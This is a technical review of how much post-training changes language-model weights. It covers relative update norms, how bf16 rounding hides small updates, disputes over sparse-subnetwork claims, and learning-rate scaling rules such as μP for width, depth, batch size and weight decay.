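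The destructive random updates in this experiment changed the effective rank of the weight matrices by only about 0.5%. This also undermines an argument in *Timber*, a 2025 paper that takes the nearly constant effective rank as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf also shrank the real update to about three quarters of its size. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on a harder science test fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, but that fall could be due to chance.

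### Checking that one model descends from the other

The norm of the difference between two sets of weights can be computed even if the models are unrelated. Altaf found that OLMo 2 1B SFT, an openly released fine-tuned model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. The fine-tuned model seems to descend from a different checkpoint, published on a separate branch. Its cosine similarity with that checkpoint was 0.995. The stable rank did not reveal the mismatch, since it was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated models and 0.080 for the real update.

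A large relative update may mean that a model has been compared with the wrong base, but it doesn't prove it. Two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms differ by √2, or 141%, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differs from its true base by 156% because its developers trained it on far more data. The cosine similarity for this model and two programming specialists was between 0.20 and 0.60, which is low but clearly above zero.

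A reported norm should come with the norm that noise would produce under the same training settings and the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. For very small updates, it should also come with a check that rounding in the stored weights has not distorted the difference.

### Sizes measured in 2026

Altaf's measurements of released models can be compared with two other sources. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) measured models trained on one or a few processors. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

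| Source | Model | Training | Relative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altaf | Seven models, 135 million to 8 billion parameters | All post-training | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| Altaf | OLMo 2 1B | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% |
| Altaf | OLMo 2 1B | DPO | 0.4% |
| Altaf | OLMo 2 1B | Reinforcement learning | 0.3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Granite-3.3 8B | Mid-training | 17.5% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Granite-3.3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.03% |
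| Runwal and colleagues | Nemotron-H 8B | Mid-training | 11.2% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Nemotron-H 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.03% |
| Verma | 14-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement learning, all weights | 0.10% |
| Verma | 32-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 0.015% |

Verma's book gives the whole-model updates as 0.001010% and 0.000145%, but lists the figures for the parts of each model without a percent sign. In the 14-billion-parameter model, these are 0.00106 for the feed-forward matrices and 0.00114 for the attention matrices. The whole-model ratio can't be a hundred times smaller than the ratios for the matrices that make up most of the model. The percent signs therefore seem to be a mistake, and the table above treats the numbers as plain fractions.

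The full update was seven times as large as the LoRA update, but LoRA may not be the only reason. The full run took 200 steps and the LoRA run 100, and the models differed in size. LoRA also left the embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights unchanged. A relative update of only 0.10% still lowered the fully trained model's score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 45.8% to 22.2%.

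In PRISM, mid-training on about 27 billion tokens moved the weights hundreds of times as far as reinforcement learning did. Runwal and colleagues give factors of 580 for Granite and 370 for Nemotron-H. The Granite factor could be anywhere from 500 to 700, because it depends on a published figure of 0.0003, which has only one significant digit. The totals also depend on which weights they include. For Nemotron-H, mid-training changed the three main types of layer by 14% to 29%, but the total change is only 11.2%, probably because it includes other weights that changed less.

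A larger change in the weights did not always improve performance more. Mid-training changed Nemotron-H's weights more than reinforcement learning did, but it lowered the model's score on a set of held-out mathematics problems from 66.6% to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 83.0%. The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. Applied directly to the original Granite model, it changed the weights by a relative 0.04%, about the same as after mid-training, but most models trained this way still scored near zero on AIME.

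Runwal and colleagues also mid-trained Granite on two mixtures of data, one with science problems and one without. The two updates had almost identical relative sizes, at 17.5% and 17.7%, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.52. After reinforcement learning on the same mathematics and programming problems, the model mid-trained on the science mixture scored 52.9% on a graduate-level science test, and the other scored 35.5%.

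## Counting changed weights, and what number formats hide

Researchers can count how many weights changed instead of adding up the sizes of the changes. The share of weights that changed has no unit, and in exact arithmetic it stays the same when someone rescales one layer against the next. But in exact arithmetic, almost every weight changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a language model's weights have a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, and AdamW moves all of these. Most weights still count as unchanged because computers store them with limited precision.

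### How bf16 rounds away a small change

Many language models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold a power of two and seven hold a fraction. The fraction bits divide the interval between one power of two and the next into 128 equal parts. Each interval is twice as long as the one below it, so the spacing between storable numbers grows with their size.

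Between 1/64 (0.015625) and 1/32 (0.03125), bf16 numbers are 0.015625/128 ≈ 0.000122 apart. A weight of 0.02 is therefore stored as 0.0200195, and the next number up is 0.0201416. Adding a step of 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, a typical size for AdamW at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, gives a result much closer to the old value than to the next one, so rounding to the nearest value leaves the weight unchanged.

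The stored value changes only when the total change exceeds half the spacing, about 0.000061. If every step moves the weight in the same direction, this takes 0.000061/0.0000002 ≈ 305 steps. If the gradients are pure noise, AdamW moves a typical weight about 10<sup>−6</sup> × √T in T steps, so reaching 0.000061 takes about 3,700 steps. Small weights change much sooner than large ones.

| Weight | Spacing of nearby bf16 values | Aligned steps of 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> until the stored value changes |
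|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 2,442 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 306 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 39 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000095 | 3 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00000012 | 1 |

These figures assume that the program keeps a running total. Reinforcement learning programs for language models typically keep it in a master copy, a second set of the weights in a 32-bit format. Near 0.02, the 32-bit spacing is about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, which is fine enough to record each step to within half a percent. The program adds every step to the master copy and rounds the total to bf16 whenever it runs the model. Without a master copy, the program adds each step directly to the bf16 weight. The sum rounds back to 0.0200195 every time, so even a million identical steps leave the weight unchanged.

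A checkpoint that holds only bf16 values can also distort the measured displacement. After 300 aligned steps, the master weight has moved by 0.00006, but the checkpoint shows no change. After 306 steps, the checkpoint shows a change of 0.000122, twice the true distance.

### A small subnetwork?

The dispute over these counts began in May 2025 with *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning, a term it also applied to preference methods such as DPO. It counted a weight as unchanged if its two bf16 values differed by no more than 10<sup>−5</sup>. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though its training lasted more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning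 left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the team argued that they form a subnetwork where the learning happens. To test this, the researchers repeated two training runs while blocking the gradients of every weight outside the subnetwork. In the run that used PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning, the restricted model solved 72.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the model trained without the restriction.

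The final weights of these two models agreed to within 10<sup>−5</sup> in 90.5% of positions, and to within 10<sup>−4</sup> in every position. The match at 10<sup>−4</sup> is weak evidence that the models are the same. At a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, gradient noise would move a typical weight by only about 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in 1,000 steps, so a trained model might match its untrained version to within 10<sup>−4</sup> almost everywhere.

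### A test that fits the number format

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) showed that a fixed threshold is unsuitable for bf16. With a threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup>, a weight that doubles from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> counts as unchanged, although the change is about 134 times the spacing between adjacent bf16 values near 10<sup>−6</sup>. For weights below about 0.002, the spacing is less than 10<sup>−5</sup>, so the threshold misses the smallest changes that bf16 can store.

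Zhu and colleagues instead treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than a thousandth of the larger one. Different bf16 values always differ by at least about 0.4%, so two weights pass this test only if their bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

The choice of threshold has a large effect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the 10<sup>−5</sup> threshold to two of the same released models. They counted 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder as unchanged, compared with 53.8% and 45.5% under the stricter test used by Zhu and colleagues. The fixed threshold therefore roughly halved the share of weights counted as changed.

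The *Sparsity Curse* data also include a supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 46.5% unchanged. A high share of unchanged weights therefore does not show which training method was used.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *RL's Razor* reports the same for training in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain why the learning rate matters. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters at a learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Comparing the sizes of the weights with the steps that Adam can take is enough to predict that 95% to 98% would stay the same. Training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, so bf16 hides most single steps at the rates where reinforcement learning works.

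### Does rounding explain which weights change?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes but argue that it only amplifies a real bias in where updates occur. Their training program keeps its optimiser state and gradient sums in 32 bits, so limited precision alone should not prevent a weight from changing over a long run.

Their main evidence is the overlap between runs. They compared five models trained from the same starting weights with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 for the matrices in one layer, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025. When they trained with two random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other,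 compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

Rounding could produce much of this overlap. The chance figures assume that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change, but in bf16 small weights change sooner, and all the runs began with the same small weights. If the smaller half of the weights each have a 90% chance of changing and the larger half a 20% chance, independently in each run, then each run changes 55% of the weights on average. The expected overlap is then 0.63, compared with 0.38 if every weight had a 55% chance of changing.

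Zhu and colleagues also rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates. But rotating and reordering also changed which positions held small weights, so an explanation based on rounding would predict the same result.

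Researchers can also test which weights matter without counting changes, by training only some of them. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics while freezing half the weights in its linear layers. The average score was 53.8% when they trained only the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, and 55.4% when they trained the other half. Training all the weights gave 57.4%. This supports the view that some weights are more useful to reinforcement learning than others, though the difference between the two halves is small.

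Even if two runs change the same weights, they may change them differently. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found that the updates of models trained separately with reinforcement learning were nearly at right angles to each other in almost every layer.

### SGD changes far fewer stored weights

In February 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues, with one new member, followed their original claim with a more extreme result. *Do We Need Adam?*, the source of the earlier comparison between AdamW and SGD, found that SGD changed far fewer stored weights than AdamW, while its average scores mostly matched or beat AdamW's. The table shows results for GRPO, with answers limited to the length used in training.

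| Model and training task | Average score, AdamW | Average score, SGD | Weights changed, AdamW | Weights changed, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6 | 55.8 | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 46.0 | 48.6 | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 41.8 | 50.5 | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic tasks of rising difficulty | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.3% | 0.16% |

These counts again use the 10<sup>−5</sup> threshold, which probably lies between how far the two optimisers moved a typical weight. The programming run made two passes through 25,000 problems in batches of 256, which is about 195 steps. With AdamW at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, gradient noise alone would move a typical weight by about 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, just above the threshold.

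With SGD, how far noise moves a weight depends on the size of the gradients. AdamW's running averages in a programming run imply that most weights had typical gradients between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>. At SGD's learning rate of 0.1, noise of that size would move a weight between 1.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> over 195 steps. Even the larger movement is at least seven times too small to count as a change, whatever the storage format.

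Most of the gap in the counts could therefore come from the threshold and rounding. Counting every change in the 32-bit master copies would probably show that both optimisers changed nearly all the weights. But SGD probably moved a typical weight 10 to 100 times less than AdamW and still reached similar scores. This estimate assumes that the gradients in the SGD run were similar to those in the AdamW run.

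Mukherjee and colleagues also give rounding as one cause of the sparsity. They suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates enough that fewer of them are rounded away.

### Rounding at random

Rounding can slow learning as well as hide it, because the program generates its training answers with the rounded weights. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2026) compared bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format. For ordinary weights, fp16 values are spaced an eighth as far apart as bf16 values, but they cover a narrower range. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems, with a master copy and a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>.

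The median weight in this model was 0.025, which has the same bf16 spacing as 0.02. After four steps, 1.16% of the weights had changed in bf16 and 9.21% in fp16. The fp16 run needed fewer iterations to reach a given reward. The model learned progressively faster in simulated formats with one, two or three more fraction bits than bf16, which supports rounding as a cause of the slower learning in bf16.

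The proposed remedy is stochastic rounding. If the master weight w lies between two neighbouring bf16 values, w<sup>−</sup> below and w<sup>+</sup> above, the program rounds up with probability

$$\frac{w-w^-}{w^+-w^-}$$

and otherwise rounds down. After one step of 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, the weight of 0.02 has a chance of about 1 in 610 of moving up by a full spacing. On average, the stored value then equals the master value.

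With stochastic rounding, bf16 training matched fp16's reward curves for models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Ordinary bf16 training with double the learning rate also matched fp16's reward curve for the smallest model. But at high rewards, its KL divergence from the original model was about 1.5 times as large as with fp16, while stochastic rounding kept the divergence close to the fp16 level.

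Stochastic rounding affects counts and norms differently. For changes smaller than one spacing, the chance that a stored weight changes is proportional to the size of the true change, with no sudden cut-off at half a spacing. But any stored weight that changes moves by a full spacing. In the example, the root-mean-square difference after one step is √610 ≈ 25 times the true step, so a norm computed from the stored weights would be far too large.

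### Training without a master copy

Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Without an fp32 master copy, a bf16 weight loses every update smaller than 1/512 of its own size to rounding. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the rounding problem is the same in reinforcement learning.

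Singh found that nine of 12 public codebases had a default or documented recipe with no master copy. Five of these nine train low-rank adapters, in which an update as large as the learning rate survives rounding. Two of those five also train a separate module that outputs the robot's actions. The other four codebases train full weight matrices. One of them, RLinf, has a reinforcement learning recipe in which an update as large as the learning rate is too small to change 94% of the weights.

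Singh checked every hundredth step to see which weights had changed. When all the trainable weights of the SmolVLA model were in bf16, a single step left 79% to 99% of them unchanged at a learning rate of 10<sup>−4</sup>, and 96% to 99.95% at 10<sup>−5</sup>. With a 32-bit master copy, at most 0.2% of the copy's values stayed the same in a step.

The next table compares success rates on simulated object-handling tasks. The runs without a master copy used a common recipe that stores most of the trainable weights in bf16.

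| Model | Learning rate | Success without a master copy | Success with a master copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gaps were largest at the lower learning rates, where even the models with a master copy had trained too little to reach their best results. At the higher rate, SmolVLA's gap shrank to 4.2 points when Singh retrained the models and had them replan more often. Singh did not test whether a higher learning rate could make up for the missing master copy.

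Without a master copy, lowering the learning rate makes each step smaller and causes more steps to disappear in rounding. A tenfold reduction can therefore reduce the actual movement more than tenfold, and the sum of the learning rates no longer predicts the path length. Adding a master copy increases the movement at the same learning rate. Singh cites two reports, each based on one random seed, in which reinforcement learning collapsed after a developer added a master copy without lowering the learning rate.

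### What to report with a count

Two counts of changed weights can be compared only if both sources state the threshold, the storage format, whether training used a master copy, and the learning rate. When both checkpoints use the same format, the clearest threshold is to count a weight as changed if any of its bits differ. The number of steps between the checkpoints also matters. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, more than 98% of the weights stayed the same over eight steps, compared with as little as 36% over the complete training runs that Zhu and colleagues examined.

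The starting weights can supply a baseline because their sizes determine which changes bf16 can store. Singh calculated that 11.6% of the weights in a sample of SmolVLA's matrices were so large that no single step at a learning rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> could change them. In 40 publicly released versions fine-tuned at that rate, a median of 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the originals, so the number format alone could account for about half of the unchanged weights.

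## How update size depends on model size, batch size and training length

Developers often use one learning rate for reinforcement learning on models of very different sizes. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), for example, uses a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> with AdamW for models of up to 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a typical weight in each model moves by about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per step. But each output of a wider layer sums over more inputs, so the same change per weight can have a larger effect.

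The table compares such a step in two square weight matrices. The last row assumes the weights have an RMS of 1/√width, a common choice for a new network.

| Measure of the step | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS of one entry | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 8 |
| Spectral norm, if the update has a single direction | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 8 |
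| Spectral norm, if the entries are independent noise | 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.8 |
| Relative update | 6.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.8 |

When the update is noise, its spectral norm is only about twice the RMS times the square root of the width.

The update's spectral norm limits how much the layer's output can change. For inputs with the same RMS, the same step per weight therefore changes the wide layer's output eight times as much as the narrow layer's if the update aligns with the input, but only 2.8 times as much if the update is noise.

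### The spectral condition

Maximal update parametrisation (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width. Its purpose is to let developers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026), in *Extending μP*, use a short form of the rules that they credit to earlier work by Greg Yang and others. For a matrix with n<sub>in</sub> inputs and n<sub>out</sub> outputs, the spectral norms of the weights and of each update should both follow

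$$\|W\|_{\text{spec}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}} \qquad \|\Delta W\|_{\text{spec}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

An input vector whose entries have an RMS of 1 has norm √n<sub>in</sub>. Multiplying that norm by the weight matrix's spectral norm gives the largest possible output norm, √n<sub>out</sub>, which also corresponds to an RMS of 1. The same calculation applies to the update, so activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) change by a similar amount at every width.

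For square matrices, the condition requires the same spectral norm at every width. In the single-direction case above, the wide matrix's step is eight times too large, so its learning rate must be an eighth of the narrow one's. This is μP's rule for Adam and AdamW, which makes a hidden matrix's learning rate proportional to 1/width. The rule assumes a single direction because the gradient from one input is the product of that input and one other vector, so it points exactly along the input.

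*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) explains that the learning rate does not need to shrink with width under plain gradient descent (SGD). In a μP network, the gradient's entries already shrink in proportion to width, so SGD's steps do too. Adam removes this shrinkage from its steps, so its learning rate has to shrink in proportion to width instead.

### The depth rule

Transformers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running total. If training changes the outputs of L blocks by equal amounts, the total changes by L times that amount when the changes agree and by about √L times when they are unrelated. A framework called CompleteP corrects for this by shrinking each block's contribution:

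$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-p}\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the running total before block ℓ, F<sub>ℓ</sub> is the block, and p is between 1/2 and 1. *MuCon* (Yi, 2026) summarises the argument for p = 1. Before training, the blocks' outputs are roughly uncorrelated, so their variances add up to about L × L<sup>−2p</sup>, and p = 1/2 is enough to stop the total from growing with depth. But when a block contains two matrices, the joint effect of changing both is L<sup>p−1</sup> times the sum of their separate effects. If p is less than 1, this joint effect vanishes as the network gets deeper, and each block behaves more and more like its linear approximation.

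The AdamW learning rate for hidden matrices doesn't depend on depth L when p = 1, but must fall as 1/√L when p = 1/2. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) derived the same depth rule for Scion, an optimiser that, like Muon, controls the spectral norm of hidden-layer updates. Learning rates tuned on shallow networks carried over to deeper ones in a language model and two kinds of image classifier.

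### Alignment soon falls

The μP rule for Adam depends on updates staying aligned with their inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested whether they do. For a layer with inputs X and outputs Y = WX, they write the relative representation change as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{a_{\Delta W}}{a_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

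where all the norms are Frobenius norms and

$$a_{\Delta W} = \frac{\|\Delta W\,X\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|} \qquad a_W = \frac{\|W X\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|}$$

The last factor in the first equation is the relative update, and the factor before it is the alignment ratio. ΔY includes only the effect of changing this layer's own weights, with its inputs held fixed. Random weights of width n have a<sub>W</sub> ≈ 1/√n, and an update from a single input has a<sub>ΔW</sub> = 1, so the alignment ratio is √n. For the two matrices in the table, the ratios are 32 and 90.5. Multiplying these ratios by the relative updates gives 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, the same eightfold difference as before.

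Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models with 20 blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048. Each run took 20,000 steps and about 21 billion tokens. They tracked the alignment ratio of a representative feed-forward layer in a narrow model and in one 16 times as wide. The ratio depended on width at the start, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in both models. From then on, equal relative updates produced equal relative changes in the layer's output, so the smaller steps μP sets for the wide model were too small.

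Weight decay corrected this. In the usual AdamW formula, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction αλ, so when μP lowers the learning rate α, it also weakens the decay. Independent weight decay raises λ to keep the product αλ constant. This makes the wide model's weights smaller, so its relative updates grow until they match the narrow model's. The table shows the best learning rate under each scheme, before μP divides it by the increase in width.

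| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

μP sets the widest model's learning rate by dividing the narrowest model's by 16. This gave the widest model its best rate under independent weight decay, but a rate eight times too low under standard weight decay, where the best rate was 0.004, half the narrowest model's. Once tuned, the widest models reached almost the same loss under all three schemes (2.801, 2.798 and 2.815), so the type of decay mainly affected whether a rate tuned on the narrowest model also worked for the widest.

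The researchers explain the fall in alignment with a simplified model of one neuron with n inputs, trained by gradient descent on batches of B examples:

$$a_{\Delta W} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio φ is the squared norm of the average gradient divided by the mean squared deviation of single examples from it. In a batch of one example, a<sub>ΔW</sub> is close to 1 at any width. In a large batch, the other examples outweigh each example's own effect. With a batch of a million tokens and φ = 0.01, the alignment ratio is 1.5 at width 128 and 4.6 at width 2,048. As φ approaches zero, the ratio falls to 1 at both widths.

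Two further experiments support this account. One used an optimiser that holds the norm of the weights fixed, so that the learning rate directly sets the relative update. With this optimiser, the best learning rate in longer runs was roughly the same at every width. The other experiment replaced μP's scaling with a learning rate that rose exponentially from a low starting value. This also let learning rates carry over between widths, though training was less stable at high rates. This result suggests that μP's main benefit in a long run is to keep the first steps small.

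### Muon and other optimisers

Muon avoids much of this problem because all the singular values of its step are about equal. A full-rank square step with a learning rate of α changes the output by α times the size of the input, whatever the input's direction. The step's alignment is therefore always 1/√n, and the original version of Muon can use one learning rate for square matrices of any width.

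Matching Muon's RMS to AdamW's removes this advantage. The multiplier 0.2√max(A, B) raises the step's spectral norm to 6.4α at width 1,024 and 18.1α at width 8,192. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, call this matching rule incorrect for scaling the learning rate with width. Using their own scaling, they trained language models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters about 1.4 times as efficiently with Muon and two related optimisers, SOAP and Shampoo, as with AdamW. With unscaled learning rates, this gain quickly disappeared as the models grew.

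Muon's learning rate may still not carry over perfectly to wider models. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) proves that a bound on how sharply the loss can curve under Muon's steps may grow as √width. Sharper curvature would require smaller steps, though the bound describes only the worst case. The paper also proposes an optimiser that normalises each row of the update and whose bound does not grow this way.

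Kosson and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, but developers usually train larger models for longer. Qiu and colleagues found that, in that setting, the fraction of the weights that weight decay removes per step should fall roughly as 1/width. Making a model eight times wider then reduces the relative update in a long run to about a third. Equal relative updates per step are therefore not the best target when the wider model also trains for longer.

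### Batch size

Averaging the gradient over more answers reduces its noise but doesn't change the average gradient, which drives learning. With four times as many answers, the noise is half as large. In plain SGD, the random part of the step therefore halves and the useful part stays the same. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is mostly noise, so the random part of its step stays the same size and the useful part doubles.

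The next table shows how quadrupling the batch size changes the total movement over a run, assuming the learning rate stays the same and the gradients are still mostly noise. Drift is the movement due to the average gradient.

| Run with four times the batch | SGD, drift | SGD, random movement | Adam, drift | Adam, random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps | Same | Half | Double | Same |
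| A quarter of the steps, so the same number of answers | A quarter | A quarter | Half | Half |

SGD needs four times the learning rate to restore both kinds of movement in the second row, and Adam needs twice the rate. These are the linear and square-root scaling rules, which Gupta and colleagues list as standard adjustments. The square-root rule stops working for Adam once the batch is large enough for the average gradient to dominate the noise, because Adam's step is already close to its maximum size. Gupta and colleagues also point out that μP's derivation assumes the same batch size at every width, although larger models often benefit from larger batches.

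Published reinforcement learning settings do not always follow these rules. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same AdamW learning rate, 10<sup>−6</sup>, for a 3-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 32 and a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 128. By the square-root rule, the second run would need a rate of 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to move its weights as far per answer as the first. The relevant batch size is the one used for each optimiser step, which can be smaller than the reported training batch size. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, a training batch has 256 prompts but the mini-batch size is 64, so each training batch supplies four steps.

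### Training length and weight decay

Longer runs usually need lower learning rates. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best rate for a 208-million-parameter model was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, over a range from 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens. With 16 times the data, the best rate was therefore about 41% as high. If the batch size and the shape of the schedule stay the same, the sum of the learning rates over the longer run is 6.6 times as large, but weights moving in a random walk would end up only 1.6 times as far from where they started. Extrapolating such a trend to much larger runs is risky, because *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the best rate at large scale is higher than predicted by a straight line fitted to smaller runs on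 a logarithmic plot.

In a long run, weight decay determines the relative update. Optimiser steps tend to make the weights larger and decay makes them smaller, until the two effects balance. In Kosson and colleagues' simplified model, with r<sub>t</sub> as the RMS of the weights after t steps,

$$r_{t+1}^2 = (1-\alpha\lambda)^2\, r_t^2 + \alpha^2$$

With learning rate α and weight decay λ, the RMS of the weights settles near √(α/2λ). The relative update then becomes proportional to √(αλ), so doubling the learning rate and halving the decay leaves it unchanged. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the relative update shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of training steps. Eventually, its size at a given step no longer depends on which constant learning rate the developer chose.

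Reaching this balance takes on the order of 1/(2αλ) steps. That is 625 steps for the pretraining values α = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, but 50 million for reinforcement learning with α = 10<sup>−6</sup> and λ = 0.01. Kosson and colleagues say their model overestimates the time, but even a hundredfold error would leave a typical reinforcement learning run far from balance. The relative update in such a run therefore depends on its own learning rate and the size of the weights inherited from pretraining. If two models reached balance in pretraining at the same learning rate, but one had four times the decay, its weights would be half as large, so the same reinforcement learning step would be twice as large relative to them.

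Weight decay also moves the weights when the reward provides no signal, because AdamW still removes a fraction αλ of each weight at every step. With the values above and a learning rate that rises and then falls linearly, decay alone would shrink each weight to 0.03% of its initial value over 20,000 steps of pretraining.

Weight decay usually has a tiny effect in reinforcement learning. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) lists a peak learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, a weight decay of 0.01 and 150 steps for its GRPO runs at two model sizes. If the optimiser is AdamW and the learning rate falls to zero, decay shrinks the weights by about 0.0004%. Gradient noise would move a weight of 0.02 by about 0.19%, roughly 500 times as much as decay. But 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> with a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by 0.01%, a third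 of the 0.03% relative update that Runwal and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning. When updates are that small, a comparison should subtract the part due to decay, which is easy to calculate from the training settings.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from pretraining, which starts from random weights and takes large steps. Reinforcement learning of language models starts from trained weights and takes steps thousands of times smaller, so the same rules may not hold.

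*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) directly tested the effect of width in small networks trained with PPO to control simulated robots. The baseline had two layers of 256 neurons, and the other networks were 2 to 16 times wider. At the default learning rate, performance fell severely as width increased. Dividing the rate by the widening factor or by its square root helped somewhat. This fits the idea that a fixed step has a larger effect in a wider network, but it doesn't establish which correction is right.

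For language models, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives the 1/width rule for fine-tuning a whole layer with a simplified version of Adam. Its GRPO experiment used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it tested the effect of the low-rank adapters' rank but not of model width. In one adapter set-up, the best learning rate was about the same at every rank and matched the best rate for training all the weights.

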